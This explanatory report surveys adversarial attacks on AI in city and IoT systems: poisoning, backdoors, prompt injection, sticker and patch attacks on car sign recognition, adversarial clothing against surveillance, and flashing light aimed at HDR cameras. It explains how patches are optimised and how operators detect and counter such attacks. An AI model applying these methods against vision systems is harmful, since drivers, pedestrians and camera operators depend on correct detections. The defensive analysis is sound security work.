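# Adversarial attacks that abruptly change AI decisions in urban and IoT systems, and how operators detect and counter them

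## How an attacker can change the decisions of AI in cities and connected devices

An adversarial attack on an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a deliberate change to the system's inputs, training or surroundings that makes its output wrong, or too slow or costly to be useful. Cities and industrial firms now use AI in many services, for example to count vehicles in camera images and adjust traffic lights, look for intruders on networks of meters, and forecast when a pump will fail. Much of the equipment belongs to the Internet of Things (IoT), the sensors, cameras, appliances and machines that exchange data over a network. Computers and controllers that monitor or move physical equipment are called operational technology (OT), and an attack on AI in that setting can block a road junction as well as put a wrong number on a screen. The operator is the person or body that runs the service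 and can intervene in it.

Each such service relies on a model, a mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, called parameters, are set by training on example data. Training finds a rule that separates lorries from shadows in the examples, without an engineer having to write it. That rule may rely on image features that no person would use, and an attacker who finds them can change the model's answer with an alteration that looks trivial. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), gives this as one possible explanation for why such weaknesses appear in so many kinds of model.

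### From the sensor to the street

In the layout that Ahmad, Maabreh and colleagues (2020), in *Developing Future Human-Centered Smart Cities*, describe, sensors around a city gather data and either send them to a central server or pass them to an edge device, a small computer close to the sensor. AI may sit at almost any level above that. According to joint guidance from nine security agencies in seven countries, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), some controllers beside the machinery already run small pre-trained models, and other models analyse readings for a whole site. Large language models (LLMs), which take in and produce text, work mostly at the business end, sometimes on data exported from the plant. (CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.)

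At a junction, for example, a camera's sensor turns light from the waiting cars into an array of numbers. A model on a roadside computer identifies the vehicles in that array and counts eleven in the northbound lane. The computer sends the count to the signal controller, which extends the green light by eight seconds. The cars move, which changes the next image, and the process repeats. No step checks the output of the previous one unless an engineer has built in a check.

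The scene in front of the sensor is the easiest part for a stranger to reach, because changing it requires no password. An adversarial patch is a printed or projected pattern computed to mislead a model, and one on a van's roof can make the model miss the van. Light or interference aimed at the sensor can spoil the image without changing the street. Anyone who can write to the network can forge a message reporting thirty cars on an empty road. This is false data injection, which sends fabricated readings to a working system without changing its model.

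If engineers train a model on street images, an attacker can also change what it learns by adding examples to those images, which is called data poisoning. An attacker with access to the model's parameters, perhaps through its supplier, can alter the model directly. Where an LLM summarises incidents or issues commands to other software, an attacker may be able to give it instructions through text in a maintenance ticket or on a web page.

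These routes can overlap. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, assume that data from daily operation are reused in periodic retraining. If so, a pattern taped to a van can distort the live count and then, through the retraining data, the next version of the model.

### Goals, stages and knowledge

Vassilev and colleagues (2025) sort attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attacker acts, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Their report is the latest final edition. NIST (2026) released a draft successor for comment on 9 November. The draft keeps these categories and focuses on agents, which are systems that plan and then act through other software.

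An integrity attack makes a system give a wrong output, such as a count of zero cars when there are eleven. An availability attack makes the system too slow, too expensive to run or unable to answer, so the count may reach the traffic-light controller after the light has changed. Sponge attacks are availability attacks that increase the energy or time a model needs for each input. The taxonomy also includes other categories, such as stealing private information about a model or its training data. Attackers often do this to prepare for an integrity or availability attack, because they can test the attack on a copy of the model first.

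In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues also count poisoning that degrades a model on all its inputs as an availability attack, because nobody can then use the model. For control room staff, it is clearer to reserve "availability" for answers that come late, use too many resources or never come, and to treat a wrong answer that arrives on time as an integrity failure, however many inputs are affected. Kiribuchi and colleagues object that the taxonomy lists model poisoning under three identifiers and has two other entries that describe the same attack with different goals. They instead classify attacks by technique, into eleven types. Neither scheme is wrong. Operators will notice different things depending on the attacker's goal, but engineers need to know the technique to decide what to repair.

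Attacks at training time corrupt what the model learns, while attacks at run time manipulate its inputs without changing the model. For example, an evasion attack alters an input just enough to change the model's answer. The table matches these classes of attack to the points in the chain.

| Where the attacker reaches the chain | When | Access needed, mostly in NIST's terms | Kind of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
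| Scene or sensor | Run time | Testing data control | Evasion |
| Message between devices | Run time | Write access to the network | False data injection |
| Training data | Training | Training data control | Data poisoning |
| Parameters | Training or supply | Model control | Model poisoning |
| Training data, and later the scene | Both | Training and testing data control | Backdoor poisoning |
| Ordinary inputs, chosen to be expensive | Run time | Query access | Energy-latency (sponge) attack |
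| Text that the system reads | Run time | Control of a document or web page | Indirect prompt injection |

Forged messages fit the scheme least well because Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platforms around a model to conventional cybersecurity. Such attacks may still have the same effect at the junction as attacks on the model itself.

Attacks differ, finally, in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's design, parameters and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about these and can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. Grey-box attacks lie in between. White-box experiments assume a lot of knowledge, and researchers run them mainly to find out how bad the worst case is. Keeping a model secret gives limited protection, since Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically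 need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model, compute the attack on it and use the same attack against the real target, which often works.

Still, a passer-by cannot submit a thousand photographs of a van to a signal controller and see the model's answers, as they might with a cloud service. Real attackers may also use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial fraud detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without mathematical optimisation.

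### Natural drift and induced change

Models also go wrong without an attacker. Drift is a change over time in a system's data, or in the relation between the data and the correct output. Dirt on a lens, or a new bus route that alters the mix of vehicles, can make the images differ from the training examples. The relation can also change while the images stay the same. For example, after the city opens a second exit lane downstream, a count of eleven no longer requires a longer green. CISA lists drift among the known risks of AI in OT and says it can reduce productivity and safety.

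An induced change is a change in data or model behaviour that an attacker causes. It can look identical to drift in the data. A vehicle count that falls from twenty to five may mean roadworks upstream, a failing camera or forged messages, and a detector that receives only the counts cannot distinguish between these causes. Even writers on the subject conflate attacks with other causes. Ahmad and colleagues' list of AI security issues includes both the accidental death of a pedestrian struck by an Uber self-driving car in 2018 and an experiment from the same year in which researchers put stickers on road signs to fool a classifier.

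Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof by the computer scientist Florian Tramèr that detecting adversarial examples, inputs altered to cause an error, is equivalent to building a classifier that resists them, and nobody has a general method for that. Searching for inputs unlike the training data may miss adversarial examples because they can resemble that data closely. Another result rules out reliable detection of unfamiliar data where it overlaps with familiar data.

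Owners of industrial plants often retrain their attack detectors on recent operating data so that slow changes in the plant do not set off alarms. While they collect this data, an attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors. The retrained detector then treats such signals as normal and raises no alarm when a real attack later produces them.

Operators distinguish an attack from a natural change mostly by using evidence from outside the model. CISA suggests that staff learn to check AI output against alternative sensors, including their own eyes and ears. If traffic has really thinned out, wire loops under the road and bus timings should show it too, whereas forged camera counts would not affect either. This test can be wrong in both directions, because a natural fault such as a dirty lens affects only one sensor, and a capable attacker may forge data from several.

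### Slow preparation, sudden effect

The speed of a change does not reliably show whether an attack caused it. The first snowfall alters every camera image in a city within an hour, while an attacker can push a reading a little further each day. An attack may also take a long time to prepare but take effect immediately.

In backdoor poisoning, an attacker adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to some training images and gives them a chosen label, so the model learns to associate the trigger with that label. The model can still perform normally on images without the trigger, so it can pass acceptance tests and go into service. Its decision then changes abruptly in the first frame that contains the trigger, even if the training images were poisoned months earlier. In one face recognition experiment, ordinary sunglasses and earrings served as triggers.

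How long an attacker needs to prepare depends largely on how often the model updates. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its users as it talked to them, and in 2016 those users corrupted it in less than 24 hours. Attacking a traffic model that engineers retrain twice a year takes longer, and its owner has more time to inspect the data.

Poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance is usually easy to notice because the model's scores on standard tests fall. Poisoning aimed at a few inputs hardly changes those scores, and Vassilev and colleagues rate it as far harder to defend against. An alarm for abrupt change will at best detect the attack when the trigger works. Investigators can then sometimes trace the error back to the training examples that caused it, a technique called poison forensics.

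### Why faster alarms are usually more often false

Two quantities describe how well a detector works. Detection delay is the time from the start of a change to the alarm. The false alarm rate is how often the detector raises an alarm when nothing has changed.

Suppose a detector monitors the vehicle count each minute. If it sounds an alarm at the first low count, it will catch an attack at once but also sound at every normal gap in traffic. Waiting for three low counts in a row avoids most of these false alarms but delays the detection of every real attack by two minutes. Engineers face the same trade-off when they adjust how low a count must be to qualify as suspicious, and formal change detectors turn it into a setting that can be calculated.

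The choice is harder in a large system. A city that checked each of its 500 cameras once a minute would run 720,000 checks a day. If one check in 10,000 gave a false alarm, staff would see 72 false alarms a day. With one real attack a year, they would face more than 26,000 false alarms for each true one. CISA wants operators to know how false positives compare with the base rate of true ones, and warns that alarm errors distract staff, lead to further mistakes and may shut down equipment unnecessarily. A sensible operator therefore requires more evidence before an alarm sounds, and accepts a longer delay.

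A second, independent sensor can shorten the detection delay and also reduce false alarms, because a gap in traffic and a camera fault seldom produce the same readings on both sensors. Very large changes also cross any reasonable threshold quickly. The trade-off between delay and false alarms matters mainly for small changes, and an attacker who knows or guesses the threshold can stay below it.

### What an operator sees and can do

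Engineers can harden a model in advance, for instance by adding attacked images with their correct labels to the training set. This generally lowers accuracy on clean images somewhat and does not stop every attack, so someone also has to monitor the model. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI and supports continuous monitoring and updating.

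Operators rarely see the attack itself. They see counts, alarms, device status and perhaps a live video feed, and afterwards they have a log of inputs and outputs. A false count appears in the same format as a true one. An availability attack has more visible symptoms, such as late responses, a processor at full load or a battery that drains too soon, but worn-out hardware can cause these too. Diagnosis takes longer because many models produce outputs without a usable explanation.

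Operators can check the live feed, compare readings from another sensor, disconnect a device, set the lights by hand or switch to a fallback, which is a simpler and usually non-AI mode such as a fixed timetable. All of these have drawbacks. A fixed timetable may lengthen queues, and CISA points out that staff who rely heavily on AI lose the manual skills they need when it fails. No operator will switch to a fallback 72 times a day. Operators have time to think when the model only makes recommendations, but a problem can escalate before anyone notices if the model controls equipment directly.

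Whether a remedy lasts depends on whether the attacker interfered with the model's input or its training. If a pattern on a van made the model miscount, removing the pattern makes it count correctly again, at least if no one has retrained it on the altered images. Restarting a poisoned model doesn't help, because the fault is in its parameters. The operator needs to restore a clean earlier copy or retrain the model on data the attacker never touched. The traffic lights may run safely on their timetable in the meantime, but the operator has to know which kind of attack occurred before returning control to the AI.

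## Altered road signs and the cameras of commercial cars

A stranger can alter the scene in front of a car's camera as easily as the scene at a junction. In *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, Gupta and Passerone (2026) compare eight kinds of attack on vehicle vision, from data poisoning to intercepted messages, and conclude that the inputs are the most exposed part of the system. Their ranking reflects how little an attacker needs. It does not measure how often a patch works against cars that people actually drive, and findings on that have changed a good deal since the first stop-sign experiments.

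### Computing a patch

A classifier is a model that scores an image against a fixed list of labels and returns the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its error, while the attacker's program keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts pixels to increase the error. For each pixel in the patch, the program calculates whether a slightly lighter or darker value would raise the error, makes that small change, and repeats the process. It leaves pixels outside the patch unchanged because the attacker can't control the rest of the scene. The same procedure can produce patches that slow a model down if the program optimizes a different target instead of the error.

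Suppose a classifier has only two labels, "stop" and "45 mph", and computes scores of 3.0 and 2.0 for a clean stop sign. The usual formula turns the difference between the scores, here $m = 1.0$, into a probability of $1/(1+e^{-m})$, so "stop" gets 73%. If each altered pixel lowers the difference by only 0.002, a patch covering 600 pixels lowers it by 1.2, to −0.2. The probability of "stop" falls only to 45%, but the label changes to "45 mph", and software that acts on the label alone drives on instead of braking.

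A patch fitted to one photograph tends to fail on the next, because the sign grows in the image as the car approaches, and the angle and light change too. Attackers therefore average the error over many views, a method called expectation over transformation:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\, L\big(f(t(x + M\cdot\delta)),\, y\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the image of the sign, $y$ is its correct label and $f$ is the model. The change to the pixels is $\delta$, and the mask $M$ equals 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. Each $t$ is a random view from a range $T$ of distances, angles and lighting, $L$ measures the error, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over views. To produce one particular wrong label, an attacker instead minimises the error against that label.

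A patch can have the highest average error and still fail at some distances. Suppose patch A moves the score difference to −1.4 at 10 metres but only to 0.7 at 30 metres, while patch B moves it to −0.2 and −0.1 at the same distances. If the error is the negative logarithm of the probability of "stop", a common choice, A averages 1.01 and B 0.77. The program therefore selects A, although the classifier still reads the sign correctly at 30 metres, which may be enough to decide the outcome for a car on the road.

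### The stop-sign stickers

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017, formally published in 2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues computed black and white stickers that made classifiers read a real stop sign as a speed limit sign. They used photographs of real signs as well as simulated changes, because simulations can miss physical effects, and they penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The stickers resembled graffiti or abstract art, which most drivers would ignore.

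One classifier, trained on American road signs, was right on 91% of ordinary test images, and the other, trained mostly on German signs, was right on 95.7%. The researchers photographed the altered sign at 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) away. An abstract design made the first classifier classify the sign as a 45 mph limit in all 15, and a graffiti design did so in two-thirds. A similar abstract design fooled the second classifier in 80%. They then filmed the sign from a car moving at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame. The abstract stickers succeeded in 84.8% of those frames with the first classifier and 87.5% with the second.

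The attack often succeeded by a small margin. From 5 feet away at 45 degrees, the first classifier assigned 37% confidence to "45 mph" and 31% to "stop". From 15 feet at 15 degrees, the second still classified the altered sign as a stop sign, with 90% confidence. Eykholt and colleagues expected a car to take a vote over several frames, in which case a few such failures of the attack would not have mattered.

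They also knew both models completely and cropped every image by hand. With a roughly random crop, the stickers produced the intended wrong label in 70% of images for one classifier and 60% for the other, although the classifiers failed to recognize the stop sign in 90% and 100%. A car's camera images are not cropped by hand, so it uses a detector, a model that has to find the signs in a whole scene as well as label them. A 2017 reply objected on this point under the title *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts an earlier round of the same dispute, about whether any printed attack survives realistic changes of view.

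Researchers soon answered the objection about detectors. Eykholt and colleagues reported that an improved version of their method fooled one. Gupta and Passerone describe another attack, ShapeShifter, which used expectation over transformation to make a detector consistently mistake stop signs for other objects. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful attack on a commercial car's sign recognition, carried out in real driving conditions. It remained unclear whether other makes had the same weakness.

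### Four cars on a car park roof

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published attacks on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) in 2025. All three were hiding attacks, in which stickers keep a car from reporting a sign at all. They were SIB (2019), FTE (2022) and RP2, the method of Eykholt and colleagues. The four cars come from a list of five models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson), but the researchers do not disclose which result belongs to which car.

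The code for the attacks was not public, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt them after consulting the original researchers. They computed each attack on two publicly available detectors, printed the stickers, and drove towards the sign at 5 mph on an empty car park roof on sunny afternoons. They made three runs for every combination. They counted an attack as successful only if the car failed to display the sign at the point where a driver would need it.

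| Attack | Success on unfamiliar models, original paper | Car 1, stop sign | Car 2, stop sign | Cars 2, 3 and 4, 25 mph sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 0 of 6 runs | 3 of 6 runs | 0 of 18 runs |
| SIB | 46.1% | 0 of 6 runs | 3 of 6 runs | 0 of 18 runs |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 6 runs | 0 of 6 runs | 0 of 18 runs |

The attacks succeeded in 6 of 90 runs (6.7%), compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. All six successes came from two of the 30 combinations, both using the stop sign and car 2. Each of the two worked in every run, so an owner of car 2 faces a 100% success rate if the attacker picks the right sticker. The earlier results also did not predict which attacks would work best. FTE failed in every run, although it had the best earlier record, including a success against an unnamed commercial car. RP2 had the worst earlier record, but it hid the stop sign from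 car 2 in all three runs when the group computed it on one of the two detectors.

With only three runs per sign, some of the zero success rates may hide a moderate weakness. An attack that works 30% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing all three runs. Wang and colleagues explain that 30 runs per sign would have taken at least ten hours, during which the light would have changed completely.

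### What the car remembers

Wang and colleagues then investigated why the attacks did so badly. They placed a sign in view of each stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and drove past the spot. Cars 2, 3 and 4 still reacted as if the sign were there. These cars had stored the sign's type and position and kept both until they passed the spot, whereas ordinary object tracking typically holds a detection for three seconds at most. Car 1 no longer retained the sign after 20 seconds, the shortest interval tested.

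With such a memory, one good look is enough for the car, so a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment of the approach. The reverse applies to an appearing attack, which makes a car report a sign that does not exist: it needs to succeed only once. Let $d$ be the distance over which the car can detect the sign, $v$ its speed and $t$ the time it needs to store a detection. The approach then contains $m = d/(vt)$ chances to store it. If the attack succeeds with probability $f_j$ at chance $j$, its success over the whole approach is

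$$\text{hiding} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j, \qquad \text{appearing} = 1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-f_j).$$

If there are five chances and $f_j = 0.5$ for each, a hiding attack succeeds in 3% of approaches and an appearing attack in 97%. A conventional success rate, averaged over frames, would be 50% for both.

Wang and colleagues recalculated the older results in this way, using new outdoor measurements at distances up to 30 metres. Even when the attacker knew the model, RP2's success rate fell from 56.8% to 6.6% and FTE's from 47.5% to 5.2%. SIB's fell from 87.1% to 45.1%. RP2 hid the sign almost perfectly beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. As with patch A, the low rate at one distance sharply reduces the product.

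The formula multiplies the chances as if they were independent, which they are not. A print that works at 15 metres may well also work at 10 in the same sunlight, in which case the true rate for hiding is higher than the product. A slow test also makes hiding harder, because the patch has to work for longer. Fifty metres take about 22 seconds at 5 mph and under four at 30 mph. If a car needs a second to store a sign and a patch hides it in 90% of those seconds, the patch hides it for the whole approach about 10% of the time at 5 mph and about two-thirds of the time at 30 mph. By the group's own formula, the car park was therefore a hard setting for hiding attacks, and the 6.7% may be too low for a road.

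Memory cannot be the whole explanation either. Car 1 had no lasting memory and displayed the stop sign in every run, while car 2 had one and was the only car that the attacks fooled. Wang and colleagues call memory a possible major factor. Differences between the cars' own models and the public detectors the group used to compute the stickers could explain as much of the result as memory might.

### Signs that do not exist

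If memory works as the formula assumes, false signs should be the more serious problem, and later tests suggest that they are. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to produce pictures that resemble logos or street art but that detectors classify as traffic signs. They drove two commercial cars past the pictures ten times for each placement, moving each car away between runs to clear its memory. The cars displayed a 5 km/h limit or a "children crossing" sign in 97% of runs. The two studies share researchers, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Both measured only the dashboard display, and neither observed a commercial car braking.

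The group tested braking in a simulator, where the car stopped for the false stop sign in all ten runs. It never stopped for older patterns. The detector recognised the new pattern from up to 30 metres away, but it recognised one of the older patterns only within about 15 metres, too late to affect the car's decision. A single detection may be enough to display a sign on the dashboard, but the detector has to recognise a false sign early for it to change how the car drives. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) also made a simulated car stop for a non-existent stop sign, using patches carried by pedestrians.

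The new pictures did not look especially natural, so an attentive road crew might notice one. Of 121 people, 21% thought they saw a real sign, and 41% thought such an image was likely to turn up in daily life.

### How far laboratory rates carry

The old sticker method still works on newer classifiers. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested it on a real 35 mph sign, with two printed bars covering about 19% of the surface. Four standard classifiers, including recent designs, read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 images. With the paper's defence, they read it correctly in 12. But the farthest photograph was taken from 4.6 metres away, and a moving car should have reacted before getting that close. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) used prints on A4 paper, which is far smaller than a road sign. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026),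 a review of 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars' perception, lists limited real-world testing among the field's main gaps.

Distance also affected the result of an outdoor test in *AdROD* (2026). A car approached a patched stop sign on a private road from 20 metres, and the patch took effect against an unprotected detector only from frame 126. If a car that remembers signs had registered this one in any earlier frame, the later misses would not have mattered. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites an earlier finding that attacks causing more than 70% missed detections can have no effect on driving once the test includes the car's tracking, planning and control software.

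Laboratory success rates therefore probably overstate the danger that hiding attacks pose to an average car, and may understate the danger from false signs. They don't reliably predict the danger to a particular car model. Car 2 was more vulnerable to two of the attacks than the academic models in the original papers, and cars of the same model with the same software presumably share a weakness. A manufacturer can find out how vulnerable its own system is only by driving it past altered signs.

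### Maps, repeated frames and second sensors

The most direct check on a sign is a map that records where signs stand. It can show a stop sign that stickers have hidden, or show that a 5 km/h limit on a motorway is wrong. Gupta and Passerone list high-definition maps as equipment on Baidu's robotaxis and Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot. Ordinary cars may have no such check. Wang and colleagues confirmed camera-based sign recognition in 13 brands. For 12 of them, including all those they tested, they found no evidence that the system combines the camera with other sources. Maps also go out of date, and a car may be unable to distinguish a temporary limit at roadworks from an attack.

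Requiring a car to detect a sign in several frames before storing it makes false signs less likely to be stored but real signs easier to hide. Suppose the car has four independent chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and an attack has a 50% chance of succeeding each time. If the car stores a sign after a single detection, a hiding attack succeeds in 6% of approaches and a false sign in 94%. If the car waits for two detections in a row, both figures become 50%. The better choice may differ by sign, since missing a real stop sign and detecting a false one on a fast road cause different accidents.

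Manufacturers can also harden the detector itself. This usually lowers accuracy on clean images, and Gupta and Passerone warn that it also adds processing time, which is a problem in a moving car that must react quickly. The defence that raised correct readings from 6 to 12 out of 16 was tested on stickers computed for other models, and its developers left the question of attackers who adapt to it for future work.

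Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and radar record shape and movement, so they are of little use for reading printed signs. They can still prevent a collision. A self-driving car that misses a stop sign will still sense cross traffic and brake, according to The Drive's *Research Shows How Self Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, although a car whose model acts on written words may drive on despite such safeguards. The number of backup sensors varies by maker. Gupta and Passerone count 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars on Waymo's current system, and eight to eleven cameras and no lidar on Tesla's.

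How a car combines its sensor data also affects how easily errors can be caught. If software merges the raw data first, an error in the camera image can spread into the combined data. If it interprets each sensor's data separately and then compares the results, checking is easier, but the car loses some of the benefit of analyzing all the data together. Khan and colleagues warn that attackers can target the combining step, and they simulated a joint attack with an infrared laser and false lidar signals that produced a phantom object. When separate results disagree, the car can at least log the disagreement, and if several cars log one at the same sign, the fleet's operator can send someone to inspect it.

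## Surveillance and traffic cameras: printed patterns, pulsed light and their detection

Unlike a car, which passes a sign within seconds, a fixed camera films the same pavement for years. Its operator therefore has a long record of how the scene normally looks and can usually check recordings. Anyone who wants to stay undetected has to fool the software the whole time they are in view. Two projects from August and September 2026 attacked cameras at different points. One used patterns printed on clothing to mislead the model, and the other used flashing light to corrupt the image before it reached any model.

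### Thirty-one million patterns

Bill Swearingen, a security professional from Kansas City, presented Project noRecognition at the Def Con hacker conference in Las Vegas on 7 August. He had run 31.7 million digital tests to find patterns that confuse surveillance software, according to Fast Company's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026). *The Camouflage Hoodie* (rawveg, 2026) reports that by 4 September, 1,138 people had pledged $194,103 for printed shirts, hoodies and neck gaiters. The garments are meant to protect privacy, but for the operator of a camera network they are a hiding attack, whatever the wearer's reasons.

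A person detector scores each region of an image and reports a person only where the score exceeds a threshold. Swearingen's programs changed a pattern, placed it on simulated people and kept the changes that lowered the score. hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), an amateur radio blog's account of the project, describes two groups of computers. One used the model's parameters to calculate each change, as the makers of road-sign patches do. The other used trial, selection and reinforcement learning to look for patterns that worked on several models. The search penalised colours that a textile printer cannot produce and detail too fine to print. Shirts covered in text or dozens of human faces had not worked, and the search converged on dense geometric noise.

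The eleven target models were five person detectors, four face detectors and two face recognition models. Swearingen also took apart the model file from Flock Safety's cameras, which read number plates in thousands of American communities. Such a file makes a white-box attack possible. The eleven models amount to fewer than eleven independent tests, because two of the person detectors share one basic design (YOLOv5) and two of the face detectors share another.

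In the best-documented result, full-coverage patterned garments made a detector extracted from a commercial camera miss 148 of 240 simulated people (61.7%), none of whom had been used to compute the patterns. A standard version of YOLOv5 missed 90%. The project also tests a solid black garment of the same size, since covering a body with anything can hide it. For example, if the black garment hides the wearer in 10% of images and the patterned one does so in 65%, the difference of 55 percentage points is attributed to the pattern. hamradio.my gives no black-garment figure to compare with the 148 misses, so it's unclear how many of them the pattern itself caused.

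Swearingen told Fast Company that he had beaten every model he tested, but one at a time. He is still looking for a single pattern that works on many of them.

### From simulation to cloth

In the first public test, Swearingen and the video producer Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with a pattern and drove it past a Flock camera. TechSpot quotes Swearingen as saying, "We proved it was effective." One demonstration with one car doesn't establish a success rate, and body panels don't fold the way a hoodie does. The detailed rates in hamradio.my's account all come from simulation. In *Project noRecognition*, Paganini (2026) calls the results promising, with "significant gaps between simulation and real-world use".

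Cloth bends and stretches as its wearer walks, which distorts the pattern printed on it. An ordinary high-definition camera also can't resolve the pattern's fine detail from 50 metres away, though large repeating tiles remain easier to resolve.

*Adversarial T-shirt* (2020) measured how much less effective patterns become when printed on clothing. Its sharpest pattern hid the wearer from a detector of the time in 82% of digital tests but only 51% of physical ones. A smoother pattern scored 74% in digital tests and 57% in physical ones, and the smoothest scored 69% and 55%. Choosing by digital score would therefore have selected the pattern that worked least well on a real shirt. A search through 31 million patterns can go wrong in the same way if its simulation overestimates how well fine detail survives in physical conditions.

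Schneier (2026), in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, worries that such clothing is mostly "security theater" and sees no reason to trust it without serious testing. That caution seems right for a buyer who needs to stay hidden. An operator has less reason to be reassured, because a garment that fails on most cameras may still work on one model, as the stickers did on one of the four cars.

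Person detection and face recognition are different problems, as Swearingen discusses on the Shared Security Podcast episode *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?* A shirt that stops software from detecting a person still leaves the face visible to a face detector. The camera also keeps recording, so an operator can later run a newer detector on the same video. Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns off the internet so that camera companies can't train on them, but any camera that films someone wearing one records a copy of the pattern.

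### Why extra light can darken a picture

Headlamps and unlit doorways on a street at night differ more in brightness than a single exposure can capture. Many cameras therefore take several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merge them, a technique called temporal high dynamic range (HDR). The short exposure keeps detail in the headlamps, and the long one keeps it in the doorways.

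An HDR camera can merge its exposures correctly only if the light stays the same from one to the next. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) violated this condition in *Lights, Camera, Attack* by pointing a flashing lamp at the camera. The flashes fall unevenly across the exposures, and longer exposures usually catch more of them. The attacker needs a clear line of sight but no access to the camera or knowledge of its software. Flicker from ordinary LED lamps can accidentally disturb HDR cameras in a similar way.

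A common way to merge is to estimate the brightness $\hat{E}$ of each point as a weighted average:

$$\hat{E} = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, I_j/\Delta t_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $I_j$ is the pixel's value in exposure $j$, $\Delta t_j$ is the length of that exposure and $w_j$ is its weight. Dividing by $\Delta t_j$ puts all exposures on the same scale. If a flash adds brightness $E_f$ only to exposure $k$, the estimate rises by $w_k E_f / \sum_j w_j$.

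Suppose a camera merges three exposures with equal weights, and each gives a doorway a brightness of 10. If a flash adds 60 to the long exposure's estimate, the merged estimate becomes (10 + 10 + 70)/3 = 30. When the camera then compresses the merged image to fit a screen's range, it treats the scene as three times brighter than it is and may darken the whole image. The flash can also completely saturate the long exposure. Software that discards saturated exposures must then rely on the short ones, which capture too little light to show the doorway.

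All of this happens in the camera's image processor. Training the detector on attacked images can't restore detail that the picture has lost.

### Eight devices under the lamp

Domeke and colleagues tested seven cameras in a dark room with the lamp two metres away, and an eighth device in a parked car. They also recorded each of the seven cameras under steady light of the same measured brightness and under flashes at random frequencies, to separate the effect of timing from glare. The percentages are shares of video frames.

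| Camera | At least 50% darker than in steady light | At least 80% darker than in steady light | At least 80% darker than in random flashing | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 50.0% | 24.9% | Intermittent blackouts |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.7% | 33.5% | Whole picture goes dark |
| Raspberry Pi Module 3 | 0% | 0% | 8.0% | Brighter, with some dark frames |
| Raspberry Pi AI Camera | 0% | 0% | 0% | Brighter |
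| Kodak PixPro FZ45 | 0% | 0% | 0% | Mostly brighter |
| onn Indoor Camera | 0% | 0% | 0% | Local loss of contrast |
| Raspberry Pi HQ (no merging) | 27.0% | 1.0% | 6.3% | Mixed |

The comparison with a lit scene makes some of these figures look worse than they are. On the Wyze, a home security camera, median brightness was 11.2 units with no lamp, 68.2 in steady light and 9.0 under attack, so the attack cut brightness by about a fifth compared with the unlit scene. The HQ camera, in the last row, took single exposures, yet over a quarter of its frames lost half their brightness, so strong flashing evidently disrupts ordinary exposure control as well. Only the deepest blackouts point to merging as the cause, and they were common on just two devices.

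An alarm based on average brightness would catch the Wyze camera's failure but not the onn camera's. The onn's picture darkened by only about 5% overall, while the contrast between a test object and its background fell by nearly half.

The eighth device was a comma 3X, which runs the driver-assistance software OpenPilot. Its screen showed a green path when the road was clear and a red one when an object was in the way, but it showed neither under the flashing lamp. A traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23 of 100 frames, whereas a speed-limit sign and a pedestrian appeared brighter, with glare. The car was parked and the researchers saw only the screen, so the test doesn't show that a moving car would fail to brake.

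Ambient light greatly weakens the attack. On the iPhone, the typical change in brightness fell from 60 units in darkness to 6 at 27 lux, about the level of a brightly lit street. In simulation, the daytime effect stayed below about 8%, and the night-time effect dropped sharply beyond ten metres. None of the eight devices was a municipal traffic camera. If the results carry over, cameras at unlit sites where a stranger can come close are most at risk, and a camera high above a lit junction is at much lower risk. Cameras that capture the whole range of brightness in a single shot should not be vulnerable to this particular attack.

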